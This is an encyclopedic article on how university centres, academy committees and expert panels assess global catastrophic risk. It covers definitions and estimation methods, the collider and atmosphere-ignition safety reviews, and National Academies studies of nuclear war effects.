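# Institutions that assess global catastrophic risk: university centres, academy committees and expert panels

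## What these institutions assess, and why ordinary methods fall short

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to humanity worldwide. The usual examples are nuclear war, severe pandemics, asteroid impacts, very large volcanic eruptions, extreme climate change and some new technologies. Most of these have never happened on the scale that worries people, so past records can't show how often they occur or how many people they would kill. Governments turn instead to groups of experts, who write structured assessments of how likely and severe a risk is and what remains uncertain. Some of these groups meet for a few months and disband, while others are permanent international panels or university research centres. The groups disagree about many things, including what counts as a catastrophe.

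### How bad is catastrophic?

Definitions of a global catastrophe differ widely in how many deaths they require. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Ćirković 2008), an early collection of papers on the subject, sets a fairly low threshold, which Baum (2009) gives in a review as roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. Ten million is about one in every 800 people alive today. *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk* (Baum and Barrett 2018) later described the book's minimum as a range, somewhere between 10,000 and 10 million deaths. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp 2024), written for the Global Challenges Foundation, requires the loss of at least 10% of the world's population, which would now mean 800 million people. The foundation, which works to raise awareness of these risks, gives a similar figure in *Components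 of Global Catastrophic Risks* but includes people seriously harmed as well as those killed. Baum and Barrett also cite a 1999 definition that starts at a quarter of humanity, or 2 billion deaths.

The choice of threshold determines which events count as global catastrophes. The influenza pandemic of 1918–1920 qualifies if the threshold is 10 million deaths, but no war or epidemic of the twentieth century qualifies if it is 10% of humanity. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US government, points out that the lower threshold would also include cancer, which kills about 10 million people every year, and heart disease, which kills more than 20 million. Since nobody means to include those, the study concludes that the definition must refer to something new or sudden.

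Baum and Barrett call all such numbers arbitrary and prefer to define a global catastrophe by its effect, as an event that exceeds what the worldwide human system can absorb and leaves that system in a much worse state. The US Congress also used no number when it defined global catastrophic risk in a 2022 law as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Willis and colleagues, who had to apply that definition, took its central idea to be collapse, meaning a fairly rapid breakdown of social and political order, usually with mass death, economic decline and the disintegration of governments. They also looked at damage to ecosystems and to people's capabilities, because a disaster with few deaths could still bring governments down.

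Existential risk is the narrower and more disputed term. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the standard definition in *Existential Risks* (2002), which applied the term to any risk whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world dictatorship that never ended could qualify even if nobody died, though not under the American law, which limits existential risk to human extinction. Rhodes and Kemp, by contrast, treat a global collapse as a possible lower bound, since nobody knows how a collapse would unfold in a world with weapons of mass destruction.

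These differences change how experts classify particular dangers. Bostrom counted an all-out nuclear war between the United States and Russia as an existential risk because nobody could be sure humanity would survive it. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* classifies nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk but explicitly not an existential one. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) finds it "not completely clear what this notion amounts to" and surveys several rival definitions. Other critics object to the moral ranking that the term implies. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, argues that Bostrom set the threshold needlessly high and so placed enormous historical violence in a lesser category.

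The dispute rests on an argument that the philosopher Derek Parfit made in 1984. He held that the difference between a disaster that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is much greater than the difference between the 99% disaster and no disaster, because extinction also prevents every later generation from existing. Baum and Barrett reply that this assumes the surviving 1% would rebuild. If the survivors never did, the loss would be close to that of extinction. Nobody has good evidence on whether they would, which seems a fair reason not to confine an assessment to extinction.

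### Why an insurer's methods fail here

A fire insurer can set prices by counting the houses that burned in past years and checking what each fire cost. This works because fires are common, next year's fires resemble last year's, and the owners survive to file claims.

The first problem is the shortage of cases. If an asteroid of a certain size has a 0.4% chance of striking in any year, the chance that 100 years of records contain no strike is 0.996^100, or about two in three. Most people would conclude from such a record that the danger was smaller than it is. As a rule of thumb, after n years without an event, a statistician can rule out, with 95% confidence, only yearly chances above about 3 in n. After a century without a strike, that means only chances above about 3% a year. Ruling out a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 would take some 30,000 years without an event, several times longer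 than writing has existed. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, use the asteroid example to support a partial remedy, counting near misses as well as hits.

Even 30,000 years might not be enough, because if a past disaster had killed everybody, nobody would be here to record it. Every living observer must therefore find a history free of such disasters, whether they are rare or fairly common. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) showed in *Anthropic Shadow* that estimates based on observed frequencies are systematically too low for catastrophes that would destroy the observers. The bias is worst for extinction and matters much less for an event that would kill a tenth of humanity, since plenty of people would survive to record it.

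Trial and error also fails for these risks, as Bostrom stressed. Societies made cars and chemical plants safer by learning from accidents, but they could not do so after an accident that ended civilisation.

These institutions therefore have to rely mostly on models. One common approach is to take records of smaller events, such as minor epidemics or solar flares, assume that their sizes follow some mathematical curve, and use the curve to estimate the chance of a giant one. Another is to split an unprecedented event into steps that do have precedents and multiply their probabilities. For a pandemic that starts in a laboratory, the steps might be an infected worker and then a failure to contain the infection. Both approaches look more objective than they are. Beard and colleagues report that two teams used the same simple model for the risk from research on modified influenza viruses and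 reached answers more than seven orders of magnitude apart, which is like the difference between once a century and once in a billion years. Using the same model did not settle the question because each team had to choose how to interpret the historical data that went into it. The calculation may also contain a plain mistake, and the chance of that can be larger than the risk being estimated.

Of the 66 sources that Beard and colleagues reviewed, 45% relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or a formal argument. Researchers disagree about whether to put numbers on such risks at all. Willis and colleagues mostly chose not to make probabilities their main product. They thought the evidence was too thin for many of the risks, and the six dangers they studied were too different to put on a single scale. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, also argues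 that analysts can express uncertainty without giving a probability. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff raised a problem with giving up numbers in *Thinking about the indeterminate* (2005), his review of a book on catastrophe by the judge Richard Posner. He asked how anyone can know that society is doing too little about these risks if nobody knows how big they are. Beard and colleagues favour using numbers because governments have to set priorities, but they want the reasoning and uncertainty published alongside them.

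### 800,000 expected deaths, and probably none

Suppose that some event has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in any given year, and would kill all 8 billion people alive. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of deaths:

8,000,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 800,000 a year.

That is about a twelfth of the number of people cancer kills each year. The probability is plausible. Willis and colleagues put the yearly chance of a supereruption, the largest class of volcanic eruption, at about 1 in 15,000, though such an eruption would be very unlikely to kill everyone.

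Yet cancer kills millions of people every year, while this event would kill nobody in almost every year. The chance that it happens is 1 in 2,500 over a four-year term of office and below 1% over a lifetime of 80 years. A minister who spent public money to cut the risk by a tenth would save 80,000 expected lives a year, but could never point to one person the programme had saved. Voters have little reason to reward the effort, because they would see its cost and no result, and a minister who ignored the risk would almost certainly leave office with a clean record. An official or a scientist deciding what to spend a career on faces the same problem.

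Psychology adds to the difficulty. Fischhoff notes that films have made the disasters easy to picture, but people cannot grasp the probabilities. They also tend to judge small risks one at a time and miss how they add up. In his example, about one car trip in 5 million ends in a fatal accident, yet about one American in 100 dies in traffic. A yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 likewise adds up to a 63% chance over 10,000 years, but that is far longer than any voter's lifetime. And protection against a global disaster benefits every country, whoever pays for it, so each has a reason to leave the cost to others. Bostrom expected markets to supply too little of it for the same reason.

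Expected deaths are a useful but limited measure. The figure of 800,000 depends on the estimated probability of 1 in 10,000, and if that estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, the figure should be 80,000 or 8 million. Some people also reject the principle that a tiny chance of a vast loss should count the same as a smaller loss that is certain. Willis and colleagues describe the objection that people today have special duties to those suffering now, and that a policy based on expected value could sacrifice them for the sake of enormous numbers of people not yet born. This objection is strongest when the calculation includes future generations, whereas the example here counts only people already alive.

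### How experts reach a joint answer

Someone has to estimate the probability, and a group can do this in two main ways. In a consensus process, the members discuss the evidence and redraft a text until they all endorse it. This gives governments a single statement that is hard to dismiss as one person's view. But the easiest way to agree is to leave out what the members dispute, and they are likely to dispute the extreme outcomes most.

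Expert elicitation collects probability judgements from each expert by a fixed procedure. The simplest version takes the average or the median. This works best if the experts judge independently, because their individual errors then tend to cancel, though errors they share remain. When a disaster needs two steps, the product of the median probabilities for each step can differ from the median probability for the whole disaster. For example, if three experts give the first step chances of 90%, 50% and 10%, and the second step, if the first occurs, chances of 10%, 50% and 90%, multiplying the two medians gives 25%. But the experts' own probabilities for the whole disaster are 9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%.

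More careful forms of expert elicitation give extra weight to experts who do well on test questions with checkable answers, but this is hard to apply to events without precedent. Superforecasters have a similar credential, a measured record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts, but Beard and colleagues note that their advantage fell markedly on questions more than 12 months ahead. In the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s, experts answer anonymously, a facilitator circulates the answers with the reasons for them, and the experts may then revise. Anonymity makes it easier for experts to change their minds or keep disagreeing with a famous colleague, but it does not protect against a badly chosen panel.

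The way a question is put to experts can matter as much as the procedure. David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural outbreak that would kill a billion people. According to Beard and colleagues, the specialists were inclined to dismiss the idea at first. Manheim then asked them for a fundamental reason why it was impossible, and had them describe what such a disease would have to be like. By the end, only one still ruled it out, because he or she thought public health measures would always stop it in time, and the rest were in reasonable agreement. None was willing to be quoted, because they feared for their reputations. A committee that had only asked for their views around a table might have reported that experts saw no risk.

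Elicitation can measure uncertainty but cannot remove it, and an estimate alone doesn't show how much evidence supports it. The UN's climate panel therefore uses separate terms for how likely an outcome is and how confident the panel is in the finding. Willis and colleagues adopt a similar scale, and warn that low confidence means the best current estimate could easily change, not that the probability is low.

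### The bodies, their tasks and five tests

The simplest institution is the ad hoc committee, a handful of scientists whom a laboratory or an official calls together to consider one urgent question. An academy committee is more formal. A national academy of sciences appoints temporary members to answer a set question, usually for a sponsor. One such committee produced the US National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024). An intergovernmental panel is a standing body that belongs to its member states; experts write its periodic assessments, and governments approve part of the text. A university centre employs researchers who largely choose their own questions while their funding lasts. In a commissioned assessment, a government or foundation pays an outside organisation to do a particular study, as the Department of Homeland Security did with RAND.

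These institutions may spot a risk that nobody has noticed, estimate its size, summarise the research, warn the public or those in power, and recommend what to do. Few do all of this. In a 2022 law, Congress required a single report to do nearly all of it. The report must give a comprehensive list of threats, including very unlikely ones, along with estimates, explanations in lay terms, a ten-year forecast and proposals for legislation. Rhodes and Kemp found no central international body with the power to foresee such risks or to coordinate the response.

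Five tests help in judging how well any of these bodies performs.

An institution's independence depends on who pays, who picks the members and who can change the text. RAND's sponsor, for example, was a department with its own duties under the same law. Readers should know about such ties, though this one does not show that the sponsor interfered.

These institutions need broad expertise because the effects of a catastrophe span several disciplines. A physicist can estimate the smoke from burning cities, but estimating who would starve requires agronomists and economists.

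The test of experts' work on tail risk, meaning unlikely outcomes that would do very great harm, is whether they examine the worst cases or only the likely ones. Beard and colleagues point out that most large models, including climate models, were not built to study catastrophe. Extreme results appear as outliers, which researchers can take seriously or attribute to a fault in the model.

Assessments have to keep pace with the risks they cover. Congress wanted its first report by December 2023 and another every ten years. The RAND study came out in 2024. A ten-year interval is ample for volcanoes but very long for biotechnology.

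The last test is uptake, or whether governments change a law, a budget or a plan because of what the experts found. Uptake can conflict with independence. Governments find it harder to disown a text they approved themselves, but the power to approve it also lets them weaken it.

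## Physicists ask whether an experiment could destroy the world, 1942 to 2010

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. According to Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023), he feared that the heat from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei, would make light nuclei in the air and sea fuse. Fusion would release more heat, causing more fusion, until the whole atmosphere had burned.

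Teller belonged to a small group of theorists who met in Berkeley that year to think about bomb designs. Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski were there too, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023). Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, went to Michigan to discuss the danger with Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project. Bethe said in 1982 that he "didn't believe it from the first minute", as Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* reports, and he thought some assumptions in Teller's calculation were unjustified.

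### Energy gained and energy lost

Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the calculation in a 1946 report, the year after the first bomb test. A nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated patch of air produces energy faster than it loses it. They counted the energy produced by reactions between nitrogen nuclei, since air is mostly nitrogen. The heated air loses energy because hot nuclei pass it to the electrons around them, which radiate it away. Air is transparent to that radiation, so it escapes without heating the next patch. Where the physics was uncertain, they chose the assumption that made the danger look greater.

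They found that energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. Losses to radiation "always overcompensate the gains", according to the summary quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The margin shrank at extreme temperatures, which they called disquieting, but only bombs far larger than any then planned could heat enough air that much. Even then, they expected electrons to lose further energy to light, which would put the fire out.

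The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds the report's case convincing, but notes that the three allowed a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way. They wanted more work done because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. They also warned that a reaction which died out after a few hundred metres might still do worldwide damage through its shock and radioactive contamination.

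The report had obvious weaknesses as a safety review. The reviewers worked for the bomb project, one of them had raised the alarm, and the report stayed classified until 1973. Few outsiders knew of the fear before 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton. According to Buck, he would have refused to go ahead if the chance of catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and the calculation had put it slightly lower. With a world population of about 2.3 billion, a three-in-a-million chance amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. Kent could find nothing in the report that would yield such a probability. When he asked Bethe about it in 2000, Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had probably made the figure up and that it was far too large.

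### Three ways a collider might end the world

The question came up again in 1999, this time in public. Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was about to switch on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. A letter in *Scientific American* raised the fear that it might create black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but added that the collider might conceivably make strangelets, lumps of a new form of matter. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible". *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study, recounts that his reply, which was meant to calm fears, seems to have started the scare.

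Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists, Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Wilczek, to gather the safety arguments into one report. The revised version, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, covers three fears.

The committee considered whether a collision could squeeze matter so tightly that it became a black hole and swallowed the Earth. Even assuming that all the energy of a collision went into the smallest possible space, it found that gravity would be about 10^22 times too weak to form a black hole.

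A collision might also destroy the vacuum. Physicists think empty space can exist in different states, roughly as water can be liquid or ice, and ours may not be the state of lowest energy. If so, a violent enough collision could shift a tiny region into a lower state. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

Strangelets took up most of the report. Ordinary nuclei contain two kinds of quark, up and down. Strange matter would also contain a third, heavier kind, the strange quark, and some theorists have speculated that it could be more stable than ordinary matter. A small lump of it, or strangelet, with a negative charge would attract a positively charged nucleus and absorb it. The strangelet would then capture electrons until its charge was negative again, absorb another nucleus, and so on until it had consumed the planet.

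For this to happen, strange matter would have to be stable, small lumps of it, called strangelets, would have to last long enough to do harm and be negatively charged, and the collider would have to make one. The committee thought each of these unlikely. Strangelets are cold and the collisions are extremely hot, so a collision would be very unlikely to produce one.

### The argument from cosmic rays

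The committee also had evidence that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been hitting the Moon, the stars and one another for billions of years, and some carry more energy than any collider can supply. If such collisions could start a disaster, many disasters should already have happened. Astronomers see none, so the chance per collision must be very small. Multiplying that chance by the number of collisions planned for the machine gives an upper limit on the danger.

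The limit on the risk of vacuum decay is very low. Jaffe and colleagues estimated that about 10^47 comparable collisions between iron nuclei had occurred naturally in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us. RHIC was to make about 2 × 10^11 collisions in ten years. Dividing the second number by the first gives a risk of at most 2 × 10^-36. Cosmic rays contain far fewer nuclei as heavy as gold, which raises the limit to 2 × 10^-26, still far too small to worry about.

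Strangelets are harder to rule out, because the speed of the debris matters. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so whatever they produce can end up almost at rest and stay on Earth. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so the debris keeps moving fast. A strangelet made on the Moon might therefore break up against lunar rock before it could grow, in which case the Moon's survival would be weak evidence that colliders are safe.

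Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz tried to avoid this problem in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999) by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Some strangelets from these collisions would be slow enough to survive and be swept up into new stars. A dangerous one would convert its star in an explosion resembling a supernova, and supernovae are rare, so this cannot happen often. But this limit also fails if a strangelet can last long enough to do damage on Earth and still decay in the millions of years before a star forms around it.

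The table gives the resulting limits for a ten-year run. The last column multiplies each limit by the 6 billion people then alive, as Kent did.

| Evidence | What it assumes | Highest risk it allows | Expected deaths at that risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival of the Moon | Iron collisions at lower energies are a fair test | 2 × 10^-11 | 0.12 |
| Survival of the Moon | Only iron collisions at RHIC's energy count | 10^-5 | 60,000 |
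| Survival of the Moon | Only gold hitting iron at lower energies counts | 2 × 10^-6 | 12,000 |
| Survival of the Moon | Only gold hitting iron at RHIC's energy counts | no useful limit | – |
| Rarity of supernovae | Strangelets last until stars form | 2 × 10^-8 | 120 |

Jaffe and colleagues took the top row most seriously, because they thought lower energies were more likely to produce strangelets. They also said their case did not depend on these limits, since basic physics already ruled out the disaster.

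### Kent's objection: what counts as safe?

The committee first argued, in the original 1999 version, that even limits on the risk of roughly 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent objected that nobody would reassure the public by offering a possible 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth. The committee then removed the phrase, tightened its figures about tenfold and stated that it was not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent (2000) noted in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that the committee had changed its argument considerably. He understood that the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the first version. As far as he knew, Brookhaven never asked for a new decision, and its website still directed readers to the old text in April 2003.

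The other group, Dar and his colleagues, made a similar mistake when they wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. Their upper limit on the risk was 2 × 10^-8 for ten years, and 500 million years is 50 million times as long. Multiplying the two gives 1, so the limit does not rule out even certain disaster over that period.

Kent accepted that the theoretical arguments were good and that the true risk might well be zero, but he asked whether the limits from cosmic rays would be reassuring enough on their own, as both groups had at first suggested. He supposed that the risk was as high as the limit allowed. At 2 × 10^-8, the expected number of deaths is 120, and he doubted that any government would approve a physics experiment certain to kill 120 people. De Rújula, who led a CERN panel on the question, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the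 world's population. But if deaths matter at all, a risk to 6 billion people has to count for more than the same risk to one person.

Kent then took an existing standard from British rules on radioactive waste, which aimed to keep the risk of an accident that might kill about five people below 1 in a million per year. Scaled to the whole world population, this gives a limit of about 10^-15 per year, and far less if future generations count. Some officials at Brookhaven and CERN had considered a looser standard, under which a new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction by an asteroid, around 10^-9 per year. Kent replied that people do not normally have the right to impose an extra risk on others just because a natural one exists.

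His figures leave out the benefits of the research, as he conceded. If discoveries in physics have even a small chance of saving many lives, the calculation should include that chance. But the laboratory would then have to argue that the benefits justified the risk, after telling the public that there was no risk worth discussing.

### CERN and the evidence from dense stars

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was meanwhile building the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Its management asked a panel of independent experts for a safety report, which appeared in 2003 and found no basis for any conceivable threat. In 2008 it commissioned an update, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008). Four of the update's five authors worked in CERN's theory division.

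The physicists assessing the LHC had to take black holes more seriously than Brookhaven had. In some newer theories, space has extra dimensions too small to notice, and gravity becomes much stronger at very short distances. If these theories are right, the LHC might produce microscopic black holes. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), a legal study, points out that the theories undermined Wilczek's original grounds for calling such black holes impossible. One of his reasons for concluding that RHIC was safe therefore held for only a few years, though the conclusion itself may well have been right.

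Ellis and colleagues compared the number of collisions planned for the LHC with the number that cosmic rays had already produced on Earth. About 10^17 proton collisions would occur in each of the LHC's two largest detectors over its planned life. More than 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays of at least equivalent energy have struck the Earth since it formed, which is equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. They also expected any black hole to evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, a process that nearly all physicists accept but nobody has directly observed.

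*Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, a companion paper by Giddings and Mangano (2008), examines the harder case, in which black holes do not evaporate. Most would start with an electric charge. If cosmic rays made charged black holes, electric forces would slow them until they stopped inside the Earth or, for the heavier ones, the Sun. Both bodies have survived for billions of years, so charged black holes must be harmless.

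Black holes with no charge are the difficult case, because those made by cosmic rays would pass straight through the Earth and the Sun, while a slow one from the LHC might stay inside the Earth. Giddings and Mangano therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, the collapsed remains of stars, which are dense enough to stop them.

The outcome depends on how far the stronger gravity reaches. If it reaches less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would grow too slowly to destroy the planet before the solar system's natural end. If it reaches further, the black hole could grow faster, but cosmic rays would then have created black holes in dense stars and destroyed them. Astronomers observe such stars that are more than a billion years old, which rules out any reach above about 1.5 nanometres, so the two arguments together cover every possible reach. Giddings and Mangano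 also made pessimistic assumptions, using the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in a star.

Ellis and colleagues used results from RHIC to assess the risk from strangelets. The mix of particles produced at RHIC matched what theory predicts at about 1.6 trillion degrees, which is too hot for strangelets to form. Ellis and colleagues expected strangelets to be even less likely at the LHC. This is good evidence, though physicists got it by running the collider whose safety had been in question.

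The safety argument based on cosmic rays does not automatically cover every future collider. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, repeated the analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the energy of the LHC. They could rule out stable charged black holes, but a small loophole remained for neutral ones, which they thought better cosmic-ray data could close. They too regarded evaporation as inevitable in theory but wanted a check that did not rely on it.

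### When the safety argument may be wrong

In a paper first circulated in 2008 and published in 2010, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, raised a more general problem. They worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and used the LHC as their test case. A safety report gives the chance of disaster on the assumption that its own reasoning is correct. The public needs to know the chance of disaster overall, which is

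P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Here X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound. P(X|A) is the chance of disaster if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is the chance if it is flawed. Suppose that a report puts the risk at 1 in a billion, that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and that the risk would be 1 in 10,000 if it were. Then

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.0001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0000001

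or about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the stated figure. Nearly all of this comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the physicists refined their calculation and got 1 in a trillion, the total would hardly change. The same goes for the figure of less than 10^-40 that Mangano mentioned in a talk at Oxford, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). The CERN physicists have never published a probability for a black-hole disaster.

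A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The supernova argument has about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step adds up to 3 in 1,000. Weapons experts have made large mistakes too. Designers at Los Alamos expected the 1954 Castle Bravo test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium.

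In 2005, five years after RHIC started running, Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the Brookhaven safety case ignored the bias that arises because only survivors can look back at the record. They corrected for this and still got a risk below 10^-12 per year.

The weak point of the formula is P(X|not A), which nobody knows how to estimate. If the risk under a flawed argument is 1 in a million instead of 1 in 10,000, the total in the example is only 2 in a billion. A mistake in a safety argument does not make the experiment dangerous. Jaffe and colleagues had already made much the same point when they wrote that the odd assumptions needed to invalidate the cosmic-ray limits would not make a dangerous strangelet any more likely.

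Ord and colleagues answered that someone still has to argue that the risk would be low if the safety argument were flawed. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, that risk would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument. Many physicists would probably find 0.15% easy to accept, but if the limit were one expected death, the risk would have to be below about 1 in 650,000, which is much harder to defend by intuition.

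A separate argument that would still hold if the first one failed helps most. Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano for providing such arguments. The black holes should evaporate. If they don't, they should keep their charge and stop in the Earth or Sun. If they lose their charge, the dense stars provide another check. If each of three such arguments had an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in a million. These three share some physics, so they are not fully independent and the real gain is smaller.

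### Who should do the checking

In all these cases the people who wanted the experiment also organised the safety review. This was partly practical, because hardly anyone outside the field can judge whether a strangelet would be negatively charged, but it left reviewers very close to the work. Wilczek sat on the committee that dealt with the fear he had publicised, and Mangano co-wrote both the dense-star paper and the CERN review that relied on it. Neither fact shows that the physics was wrong, but sceptics have little reason to be reassured by such reviews, and Kent worried that the public would see them as meant to defend a decision already made.

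Kent wanted the question of how much risk the public should bear settled separately from the physics. He proposed that society agree on a limit before anyone builds a machine, and that research on whether the machine meets it start early and include experts with no stake in the result. Ord and colleagues wanted a group with expertise beyond theoretical physics. They also suggested that a blue team try to assess the risk objectively, that a red team try to show that the danger is real, and that each criticise the other in turn. Posner, the judge, went further and proposed a science court.

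An outside body would still struggle to apply Kent's limit of 10^-15 a year. If a safety argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, then under the formula the body would have to show that the risk is below 10^-12 a year even if the argument fails. No review is likely to manage that, so a strict limit could block any experiment for which somebody can imagine a disaster. The reviewers would have to judge which imagined disasters deserve an answer. A red team seems the easiest of these proposals to adopt, because it needs no agreement on a limit and would cost very little compared with a collider.

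## Academy committees and the effects of nuclear war, 1975 to 2027

The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 scattered radioactive ash, or fallout, over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. One of the crew died, and people in many countries became alarmed about fallout. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for a large study of radiation by the US National Academy of Sciences. The Academy's scientists reported in 1956 that even small doses could cause genetic damage, though Americans were then receiving far more radiation from medical X-rays than from fallout. The UN General Assembly set up its own Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) in 1955. Its member states send scientists to represent them, and it still operates. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere.

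Those scientists could measure fallout in soil, milk and bones. But researchers studying the global effects of a nuclear war have only the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as evidence, and the governments that know most about the weapons keep much of what they know secret.

### How an academy study works

A government agency usually pays for an academy study, sometimes because Congress has told it to. The National Academies are a private organisation, although Congress founded the oldest of them in 1863. Their staff first work with the sponsor to write a statement of task, which sets the study's questions and limits, and to agree on a schedule and budget. A governing committee must approve the plan. According to the National Academy of Engineering, one of the three academies, this committee often requires changes and occasionally rejects a study.

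The academies then choose the members, who serve as individuals and do not represent their employers. Together they are supposed to have the right expertise and a balance of views. A person with a conflict of interest, such as a financial stake in the outcome, normally can't serve. The National Academies make an exception only if they cannot find an available person with the same expertise and no conflict, and they must then disclose the conflict publicly. The system depends on members declaring their interests. Taylor reported in *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy* that the academies began to revise their policy in 2017 because some committee members had not disclosed ties to industry. Four years later the watchdog group POGO (2021) was still complaining about undisclosed conflicts, and sent the academies 11 recommendations.

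The committee collects evidence from published research, written submissions and invited speakers. With few exceptions, the public can attend the evidence sessions and read the submissions. The members then deliberate in private. The academies never release the drafts, so outsiders cannot see what the members disagreed about or how they came to soften a sentence.

Outside experts, whose names the committee does not learn until publication, check that the draft is accurate and impartial and that it answers the statement of task without going beyond it. The committee must reply to every comment but does not have to agree, and independent monitors decide whether the replies are good enough. Reviewers do not endorse the conclusions or see the final version. The sponsor then receives the finished report and has no chance to suggest changes.

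A sponsor therefore has most influence at the beginning, when it helps to write the question that reviewers will hold the committee to. It can't remove an awkward finding later. The National Academies' *Principles and practices that guide our work* also requires every sponsor's consent to any substantial change in a project once it has started. The same rules exclude work that calls for value judgements or looks like advocacy. A committee can report that a war would ruin harvests, but it would have trouble concluding that a particular nuclear strategy is therefore unwise.

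### Dust, ozone and a missing mechanism

In 1975 the academy published its first study of the worldwide effects of nuclear war, which the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had requested. The committee assumed a war in which the superpowers exploded 10,000 megatons, about half of what they had. It found that nitrogen oxides from the fireballs would destroy 30% to 70% of the ozone over the northern hemisphere, letting in much more ultraviolet light. It also compared the dust from the explosions with the dust from the 1883 Krakatoa eruption, and expected only a small fall in temperature. In a covering letter, the academy's president wrote that humanity would probably survive, and some scientists complained that this made nuclear war sound tolerable.

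The committee had not considered smoke from burning cities and forests. Outside reviewers are good at catching errors in a draft, but they can easily overlook what the committee missed if they think about the problem in the same way.

Two atmospheric chemists, Paul Crutzen and John Birks, noticed the omission in 1982. They had set out to study ozone, but when they estimated how much smoke the fires would make, they found it could block most of the sunlight over much of the northern hemisphere. According to an account carried by Portside, their article prompted several studies. One took place at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. In another, Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and the astronomer Carl Sagan called the effect nuclear winter.

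### Sagan and Teller

Smoke from a burning city contains soot, which absorbs sunlight. In the lower atmosphere, rain washes soot out within days or weeks. The stratosphere, the layer above the weather, has no rain, so soot that gets there can stay for years. Sunlight heats the soot, which warms the air around it, and the rising air carries the soot higher. In 2017, smoke from Canadian wildfires rose this way from about 12 to 23 kilometres in two months. A nuclear war could put far more smoke into the stratosphere, which would make the ground below dark and cold.

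The five researchers published their results in *Science* in December 1983, almost two months after Sagan announced them in a Sunday magazine. They calculated that a war of several thousand megatons could lower temperatures on land to between −15 and −25 °C, and that even 100 megatons might have a large effect if the bombs fell on cities. Their crude model treated the atmosphere as one column of air above a planet without oceans, so it left out the warmth of the sea and the winds that would bring it ashore.

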